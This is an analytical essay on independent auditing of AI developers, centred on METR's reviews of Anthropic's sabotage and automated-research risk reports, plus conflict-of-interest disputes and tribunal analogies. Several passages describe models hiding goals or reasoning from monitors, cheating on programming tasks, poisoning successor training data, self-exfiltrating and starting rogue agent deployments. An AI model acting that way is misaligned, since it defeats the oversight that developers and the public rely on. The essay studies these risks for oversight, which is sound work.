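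Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account. OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news site reported on the design of its Astra model in September. It suspected the three of passing information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face logs. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to him. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the news site.

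In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that there had been "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. A spokeswoman told *The Wall Street Journal*, the source for Mint's report, that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

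The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. In posts included in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

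The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had done. An outsider therefore can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate complaint about secret messages and also be glad to lose a troublesome employee.

The dismissals may discourage others whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Employees who don't know which conversations would count as a breach will probably avoid all of them, and assessors won't know what they have missed. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff can interact with auditors. Such rules would also protect the developer, which could point to the rule an employee had broken. METR's October proposal that developers allow private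 staff interviews would help only if those rules also protected employees afterwards.

### METR's funding and ties

METR's critics focus on its finances and its staff's friendships. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. His main evidence is METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those companies' staff also work. He argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

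METR says that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but that developers provide access and tokens (units of model use, which they normally sell). Gyges points out that these tokens are worth a great deal of money. When METR uses them to test the developer's own model, they are more like a factory letting an inspector run its machines than like a payment. But METR also uses tokens for its general research and engineering, and would otherwise have to pay for them, so a developer that withdrew them could hurt METR well beyond one assessment.

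The argument about donors is more indirect. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who have also invested in Anthropic. Gyges says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. A widely read post by the writer Kevin Bass claims that the value of the couple's Anthropic stake therefore supports Anthropic's own evaluator. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify this claim. It quotes Moskovitz's reply that his foundation holds all the shares and he does not benefit personally from them. It also quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who said the shares did not go to his organisation.

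None of this shows that a donor has influenced a METR finding, and METR has published at least one report that badly embarrassed OpenAI. That report, on the Hugging Face attack, helped set off a national panic about AI safety. However, most of the alleged ties are to Anthropic, not OpenAI.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks individual motives are the wrong thing to argue about. The same few donors fund many of the assessors, and staff move between the assessors, the donors' charities and the AI companies. He applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy: would a reasonable person outside METR trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of staff conflicts? Readers can apply that test only if METR publishes the details.

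The field's conflict-of-interest rules have gaps that are easy to fix. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the company they are evaluating. It does not cover someone who left the company last month, or someone discussing a job there, as one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November was. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The forum could adopt a similar period and bar anyone from assessing a company while negotiating a job with it. Friendships are harder to regulate in a field this small, because excluding everyone who knows someone at a major developer might exclude most of the people who know how to test a model.

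METR has some safeguards. Clubic reports that METR keeps the work of its team at Anthropic hidden from the rest of its staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR has also promised that its report will describe the limits on its scope and access.

### Grading how much an audit can show

Readers need a way to compare assessments made on such different terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. A level indicates how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An audit with a high assurance level could therefore conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor.

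At the first level, auditors examine a particular system with limited time and access, and rely heavily on what the developer tells them. This resembles the outside testing that developers have already allowed. At each higher level, auditors get more time and more non-public information, look at more of the organisation, and take less on trust. At the fourth level, they monitor the company continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues think this would be strong enough to support an international treaty on AI, but nobody yet knows how to do it.

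METR's work at Anthropic goes beyond the first level because the team can study the company's practices as well as its models, using much of the same evidence as employees. OpenAI's agreements are closer to the first level, although Apollo's four months inside the company are far longer than the few days assessors often used to get. Both arrangements fall far short of the fourth level. An assessor is poorly placed to catch a developer hiding something if the developer selects the assessor's contacts and documents.

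The scale makes it harder to present a brief test as a full audit. But it mostly concerns access and thoroughness, and an auditor with excellent access might still be biased by the hope of a job at the company. A report that states its assurance level should also identify who chose the assessor, who paid, and who could edit the text.

### The credit-rating comparison

Keller Scholl's warning about credit rating agencies concerned both selection and payment, because the banks chose the agencies and paid their fees. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report.

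AI assessors resemble the credit rating agencies in one important way, since the developer chooses them and can decline to invite them back. But METR takes no fee for its assessments, and a favourable report isn't yet as commercially valuable as a top credit rating was, because many investors could buy only highly rated securities. If governments or insurers start to require a favourable report, the comparison will become more accurate, because developers will have much more reason to look for a lenient assessor and new firms will have more reason to be lenient.

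Changing who selects and pays auditors can make them more honest, as an experiment in Gujarat, India, shows (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

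The researchers introduced these changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped. Random assignment would be hard to copy in AI as long as only a few teams can do the assessments. Developers could more easily copy the central pool and the repeat measurements, for instance by paying into a common fund that covers assessments and pays a second team to rerun a sample of the tests.

### The bank-examiner comparison

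Anthropic prefers to compare its embedded assessors to the government examiners who work inside large banks. In both cases the company understands its own risks better than any outsider can, and someone there all year will notice things that a visitor would miss. Anthropic admits that the parallel isn't perfect.

The biggest difference is authority. A bank can't expel its examiners, and they can demand records and begin proceedings that end in penalties. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Large banks also get whole teams of rotating examiners, as the security consultant Jacob Krell points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

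METR has one advantage over American bank examiners in that it can tell the public what it finds, which is the main source of its influence. Examiners' findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish its rating.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee results either. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had identified many of the problems, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

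A developer could give its assessors some of an examiner's security without waiting for a new law. It could sign a fixed-term contract of, say, two years, pay any costs into an independent account at the start, and agree that the assessors may publish the reasons if the company ends the contract early. The assessors would still have no power to stop a release, but they could report bad news in the first month without worrying about losing the contract.

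## Reviewing the developer's argument or making one's own

An assessor with access and the right to publish can read the developer's risk report or safety case and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. She can also choose a question, gather evidence and publish a conclusion of her own. Disability agencies pay for both kinds of work, using medical consultants for the first and independent examiners for the second. METR has done both on Anthropic's models, sometimes within the same few weeks.

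### How METR grades a risk report

A risk report or safety case has a main conclusion, some claims that would together make it true, and evidence for each claim. Anthropic's pilot report of summer 2025 concerned sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It listed nine routes to disaster, such as a model hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company. It then made three claims that would lower the risk on every route:

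1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

A reviewer can dispute the evidence for a claim, or accept all the claims and argue that they don't add up to the conclusion. For example, there might be a tenth route that Anthropic didn't list. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessors judged each major claim in three ways:

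- **Adequacy of information.** Has Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or are there gaps that it could easily fill?
- **Analytical rigour.** Does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic suitably confident in it?
- **Agreement.** Does METR think there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or anywhere else?

METR also grades each of its objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the pilot report or in the two Anthropic reports it reviewed in spring 2026.

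Under these definitions, METR can agree with a conclusion for reasons Anthropic never gave, and an issue is critical only if it casts doubt on the conclusion. A developer could therefore argue very badly for a conclusion METR accepts for other reasons, and METR would report no critical issues.

### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4

The pilot review began in August 2025. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which it called an assurance checklist. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability relevant to a threshold. Another was that Anthropic had never seen the model deliberately underperform in a test. A third was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning.

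That third assumption matters because models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that reasoning. If training penalizes a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to deceive without writing about it.

Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked into it, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR needed only a precise question and a follow-up to correct a mistake Anthropic had made about its own model.

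METR had less success in checking the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen what the company had written, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one such employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person could hardly know whether every answer was right. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

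METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could be reasoning about bad goals "instinctually", without writing anything down. It was also unimpressed by experiments in which teams of auditors found an objective that researchers had planted in a model. The planted behaviour was broad and easy to trigger, so success there was little evidence that Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage.

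Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three and nine. The changes help readers of the risk report, but the published grades describe a document METR had already helped to correct. A regulator who wants to know how well Anthropic reasons without help should look at the grades for the first draft.

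### Whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals

By March 2026, when METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's argument had eight routes and four general claims. METR's assessors agreed in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but were "uncertain" about one of the four claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. This assessment combined simulated scenarios, monitoring, outside testing and attempts to read the model's internal workings.

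Another claim was that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. METR agreed, but how reassuring this is depends on whether a model with such goals could have hidden them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models trained in this way have dangerous goals, and that harmless models always pass the assessment. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that this model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.5%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4%.

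METR was uncertain mainly because it expected the model to recognise many of the simulated scenarios as artificial, and because it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR had also found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than a tenth of runs. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but an assessment that missed some bad behaviour may also have missed worse behaviour.

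If the assessment can't show that the model's goals are safe, Anthropic's argument has to rely more on the model's limited abilities. The fourth general claim was that Opus 4.6 was too poor at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's safeguards. METR agreed, but thought the report had very little evidence of how capable the model was at its best. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, a method METR didn't think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

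Anthropic also told METR in private messages that an experiment on secret sabotage had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed problems.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, published on 8 May, also centred on this survey. It examined the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the range on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied instead on the opinions of 16 employees.

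The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven of the 16 chose it. Of the other five, three thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and concluded that they had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

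That was inaccurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it means the company counted a missing answer as a no. METR proposed saying that one participant hadn't directly answered and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

Even 16 clear answers would have shown little, because the lowest option, "unlikely", was so broad. If every employee had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague, all 16 would have chosen it. A committee that read "none of the participants believed" might think the chance was tiny. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

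The follow-up could also only shift the result towards lower risk, because Anthropic went back only to the five whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of them may well have misread the question, but so may some of the other 11. An employee may also find it harder to stand by an alarming answer in a direct message from a colleague than on a form. METR treated this as a minor issue because nothing it was told suggested strong pressure, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It would have been fairer to clarify the question and ask all 16 again.

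The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the safety level that a yes would have triggered, and its introduction called the survey a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, partly because of its own 2025 trial with programmers.

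### A true conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR objected to the logic of the argument as well as to the survey. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. But AI might make research much faster without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. METR's grades for the three main steps were:

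| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 isn't close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

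So METR accepted the first claim and the conclusion, but wasn't sure that the conclusion followed from the claim. It believed the conclusion largely because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. With only the risk report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

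Much of this extra evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the model. A developer can observe months of public use without disaster only after taking the risk of release. The evidence also doesn't transfer easily to a more capable model. By May, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the February report nor METR's review of it applied to that model.

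The grading scheme makes this problem easy to miss. METR rated none of the chapter's issues critical, but said that without the outside evidence it would have rated some of them critical unless Anthropic had supplied more evidence of its own. A reader who looks only at the "agree" column would think that Anthropic's own evidence had established the claim. METR could fix this by adding a fourth grade for whether the developer's evidence was enough to establish the claim on the day the developer made its decision, which in this case it was not.

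METR published two versions of the review. The original treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version leaves it out of the grades, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and describes it in an appendix. METR (2026) recommends the original to readers. This is sensible, because anyone who read only the updated version's summary would be told that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

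The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither, but METR knew that a veto was possible while it was writing, and readers cannot tell whether that led METR to soften its review. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

### What METR found when it chose the question

METR was already moving beyond reviews. In its March review, it had recommended that someone try to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR published its own attempt two weeks later.

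METR also began a larger project in February. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the assessors studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing. They tested each company's most capable internal models and received private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessors concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

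That sounds much more alarming than METR's March review, which covered much the same weeks and agreed with Anthropic that a lasting rogue deployment inside the company contributed little to the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6. Both findings can be true because a minimal rogue deployment might be small and easy to shut down, and because the larger study covered four companies and their best internal models, not just Opus 4.6.

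METR's two conclusions differ mostly because it was answering different questions. Anthropic asked METR whether the risk of catastrophe was very low, and METR said yes. In its own assessment, METR asked whether agents could take an early step towards catastrophe, and concluded that they plausibly could. Someone who read only the review would learn that METR thought the danger was small, but not how far an agent might get.

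Studying four companies at once also showed that the problem wasn't limited to one of them, which a review of a single company's report can't show. In the May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices, but it didn't look at what the other companies were doing.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises its 186 pages, which cover February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence. It also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

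thezvi gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. The gap also shows a limit of reviewing. While Anthropic didn't know about it, an outsider could have read every word of the company's argument about weapons without finding it. An assessor who regularly sent the model harmless imitations of forbidden requests might have noticed. SecureBio's pilot review of the chemical and biological chapter will therefore be more useful if it includes some testing of the safeguards as well as criticism of the argument.

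On automated research, Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its work, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the public report and a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

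METR spent about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on its own investigation of whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any increase was due to AI. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, internal forecasts and surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In its 5 November report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

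The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

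Anthropic's August statement may still have been literally true. METR compared two periods, whereas Anthropic compared research with and without AI. Suppose progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the additional 0.9. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A reader who learned only that AI hadn't doubled the speed of research could easily miss that overall progress had nearly doubled.

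METR was as sceptical of alarming surveys as it had been of reassuring ones. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. This consistency is a reason to trust METR's judgement. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team also hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming its own forecast.

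But there are reasons to doubt the figure. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR's team disagreed on some points. The index measures tasks that a computer can grade, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

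### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

METR's estimate is very close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Anthropic measures that doubling partly against the fastest progress it made earlier without much help from AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The published numbers are inconclusive, because the benchmark estimate of 1.9 is just under double and its range extends well above and below 2. If the earlier period was unusually slow, Anthropic may have had a faster period that makes a better baseline, and the ratio would then be lower. But if AI was already helping before October 2025, a baseline without that help would be slower and the ratio higher. On the public evidence, an assessor could say that the threshold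 may well have been crossed.

The threshold's other condition is easier to meet because it requires only that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The condition would still be met even if METR's estimate of 80% were far too high.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. METR had supplied findings and an opinion about the pace of progress, and one of its staff had given an opinion about the threshold, but Anthropic still had to make the determination.

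### Evidence that readers can't see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of its data. METR is allowed to tell readers what kinds of access it had and whether its conclusions depend on redacted material, and it says some of them do. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

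McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a good reason to withhold a training method from the public, but a weaker one to withhold a rough explanation of why METR saw no bottlenecks. However, outsiders can't tell whether METR could have written such an explanation without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

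thezvi suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for rapid acceleration than the public evidence does. That may be true, but the same pages may also contain details that would make a reader more doubtful. According to Infobae, researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret some of the data.

Anthropic had needed far fewer changes to the reviews:

| METR's work | What METR concluded | What companies removed or changed in METR's text |
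|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Agreed, but was uncertain whether the model could hide its goals | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
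| Acceleration report, November 2026 | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Part of the explanation is that a reviewer mostly discusses an argument that the developer has already decided to publish. An assessor who does her own investigation will often need unpublished information, so she can learn more than a reviewer but may not be able to publish as much of it. The Frontier Risk Report suggests that this isn't inevitable. METR used private information from four companies to write it, and still said that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

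An assessor who reaches her own conclusion may still rely on the developer's evidence. METR calculated Anthropic's acceleration from Anthropic's index, and two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback. If the index is misleading, METR and Anthropic could both be wrong in the same way, so McCandlish's agreement with METR is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had measured progress separately.

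### When to use each kind of assessment

A review works best when a developer has made a detailed argument and a decision depends on whether that argument is good enough. A reviewer can catch a miscounted answer, a survey option that is too broad or a missing step in the logic, and readers can check most of these criticisms. But she is unlikely to find a danger the developer has overlooked or concealed, and her agreement means little if the developer asked her an easy question.

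An independent investigation is better for finding what the developer missed, or for comparing companies, but nobody may be able to review the investigator's work. When METR criticised the February risk report, readers could compare the two documents and decide who was right. For the November report, readers have only METR's conclusions and the evidence Anthropic allowed it to show.

Another assessor could read the full version and publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. She should have no part in the original work, and Anthropic shouldn't choose her. thezvi favours something more forceful, a congressional subpoena for the full report and whatever else the company knows.

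Neither kind of work has been quick. METR's fastest review of an Anthropic report took about four weeks, and the others took nine or ten. Developers often want to release a model sooner than that. For an outsider's judgement to affect the release, she needs her tests ready before the model is finished, and she may have to review the developer's argument in pieces as the company writes it.

For an important threshold, it would be worth having the same team make its own assessment and then review the developer's argument. The assessors would first run their own tests and write down how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold. They would read the developer's argument only after that, so that its conclusion couldn't influence their first estimate, and then make a second estimate. Their final report would give both estimates and explain any change. If they agreed with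 the developer, the decision-maker could see whether the developer's argument had persuaded them or whether, as with Opus 4.6, they had believed the conclusion for other reasons.

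## How a panel reaches one answer

Given the same evidence, one assessor may put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 25% and another at 85%. The decision-maker needs one answer, so someone has to combine their judgements. Tribunals, injury compensation schemes and drug trials routinely combine expert judgements. Their procedures differ most in whether the experts commit to a judgement before hearing each other's, and in what happens if they still disagree afterwards.

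### A judge, a doctor and a disability specialist

People in England and Wales who are refused personal independence payment, a benefit for those whose health makes daily life or getting around difficult, can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Composition of the First-tier Tribunal* (2024), the panel normally has a judge, a doctor and a member with a disability qualification, usually someone who works with disabled people or is disabled. Scotland's rules, in *Composition of the First-tier Tribunal when deciding an appeal* (2018), require a similar mix.

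The members read the documents before the hearing, and two judges of the Upper Tribunal held in 2013 that this reading is part of deciding the appeal. But the practice direction doesn't require members to record their own views before they discuss the case, so a hesitant member can move towards the judge's opinion without anyone noticing.

If the members can't agree, the majority decides. *The First-tier Tribunal and Upper Tribunal (Composition of Tribunal) Order 2008* (2008) also gives the presiding member, who is the judge, a casting vote in a tie. In appeals about fitness for work, usually only a judge and a doctor sit, so the judge can overrule the doctor even on a medical question, such as how far the claimant can walk.

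The judge also writes any statement of reasons. Legal Action Group's *Majority or unanimity*, a guide to tribunal practice, advises members to make every effort to agree before voting. One way to reach agreement is to let the minority read the majority's written reasons before the decision is final.

The guide also discusses *Brown v Minister of Pensions* (1946), a Scottish case about war pensions. The law gave claimants the benefit of any reasonable doubt, and the court thought the legal chairman's dissent should itself have convinced the other members that there was reasonable doubt. The same reasoning could apply to an AI threshold. If a developer must add safeguards unless experts can rule out that its system has crossed the threshold, one well-argued dissent may show that the experts can't rule it out, even if the majority disagrees.

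### Medical Panels in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria sends disputed medical questions about injured workers to panels of doctors, whose answers bind the courts. Under the procedure in Medical Panels (2025), the convenor, a doctor who runs the system, first checks that the question is clear and that a panel can lawfully answer it. He won't convene a panel until the person asking has fixed any defect. If someone asked him whether an AI model was "Critical", he would probably want to know what "many hardened systems" meant before choosing a panel.

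The convenor then picks members whose specialties suit the injury. According to Medical Panels' *Medical practitioners*, he has a standing list of 252 doctors with three-year appointments. He excludes anyone who has treated the worker or examined her outside a panel.

The parties must share their documents. An insurer that relies on secret video of the worker must identify the relevant parts and explain what they prove. The panel then asks the worker to comment on the footage. Panel members who examine her should tell her about any information that contradicts her account and invite her to reply.

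Afterwards the members confer and try to reach a consensus. They don't have to give separate opinions first, and they decide for themselves how to resolve disagreements. The presiding member drafts the opinion and the reasons, and the others review them. A court may therefore receive a single agreed answer without learning how close the panel came to a different one.

*Wingfoot v Kocak* is the leading case on what these panels do. Eyup Kocak injured his neck at work in 1996 and went to court in 2009 after his symptoms got worse. A panel concluded that his current condition did not result from the old injury, which ended his claim for compensation under the state scheme. His employer argued that the opinion also bound a second court, where Kocak was seeking permission to sue for damages. Kocak asked a court to quash the opinion, partly because he thought its reasons were inadequate.

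In *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd & Anor v Eyup Kocak & Ors* (2013), the High Court of Australia held that a medical panel's opinion bound only the dispute in which the medical question had arisen, and that the panel's reasons were adequate. The opinion of a panel assessing AI systems should have similar limits, so a finding that a model is below a cyber threshold shouldn't settle the question for a retrained version.

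The judges, French, Crennan and colleagues, described the panel's role as "neither arbitral nor adjudicative". Its members must form their own opinion by applying their own expertise. They may give weight to the opinions of the worker's doctor and the insurer's doctor, but they don't choose between them or assess either doctor's work. Their written reasons must show how they actually reached their opinion.

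In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mainly judged whether Anthropic's argument held up. A panel on the Victorian model would have to decide whether the AI system had crossed the threshold, even if it found gaps in the developer's argument. It would also need more evidence than a reviewer does. Victorian doctors can examine the worker themselves, and an AI panel would similarly need the original test logs and the power to order further tests.

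Two rulings from 2025 show how courts apply the duty to give reasons. *Review panel wrong-footed by wingfoot* (Hunt, 2025) describes a panel in New South Wales that attributed a torn spinal disc to a car accident, although neither side had raised the possibility of a tear. The court overturned the decision because the panel hadn't explained its finding or given the insurer a chance to respond. *Medical* (Madden, 2025) reports a Victorian case in which a panel didn't explain why it hadn't found that a patient had pain syndrome. The court held that this omission did not in itself show that the panel had failed to consider the question.

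The Victorian ruling follows from *Wingfoot*. *The standard required of a written statement of reasons* (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, 2013) explains that a panel need not say why it didn't reach an opinion that someone else held. An AI panel should have to explain more. If it rejects an outside tester's evidence that a model is dangerous, the public will bear the risk of a mistake and should know why the panel rejected the evidence.

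Binding answers can also be inconsistent. A case note on the Australian website Aisles describes a worker with eye injuries whom one Medical Panel rated 55% impaired and another rated 0% impaired. He asked a court to quash the second opinion.

### Endpoint committees in clinical trials

A trial of a heart drug may involve counting heart attacks at hundreds of hospitals, whose doctors don't all diagnose them the same way. Many trials therefore have an endpoint committee of specialists who decide which reported events count. The committee follows a charter that the trial's organisers write before the results come in.

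The charter defines each event. For a heart attack, it usually requires a rise or fall in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with at least one reading above a set limit. The patient must also have other evidence of a blocked blood supply, such as chest pain or certain changes on a heart trace.

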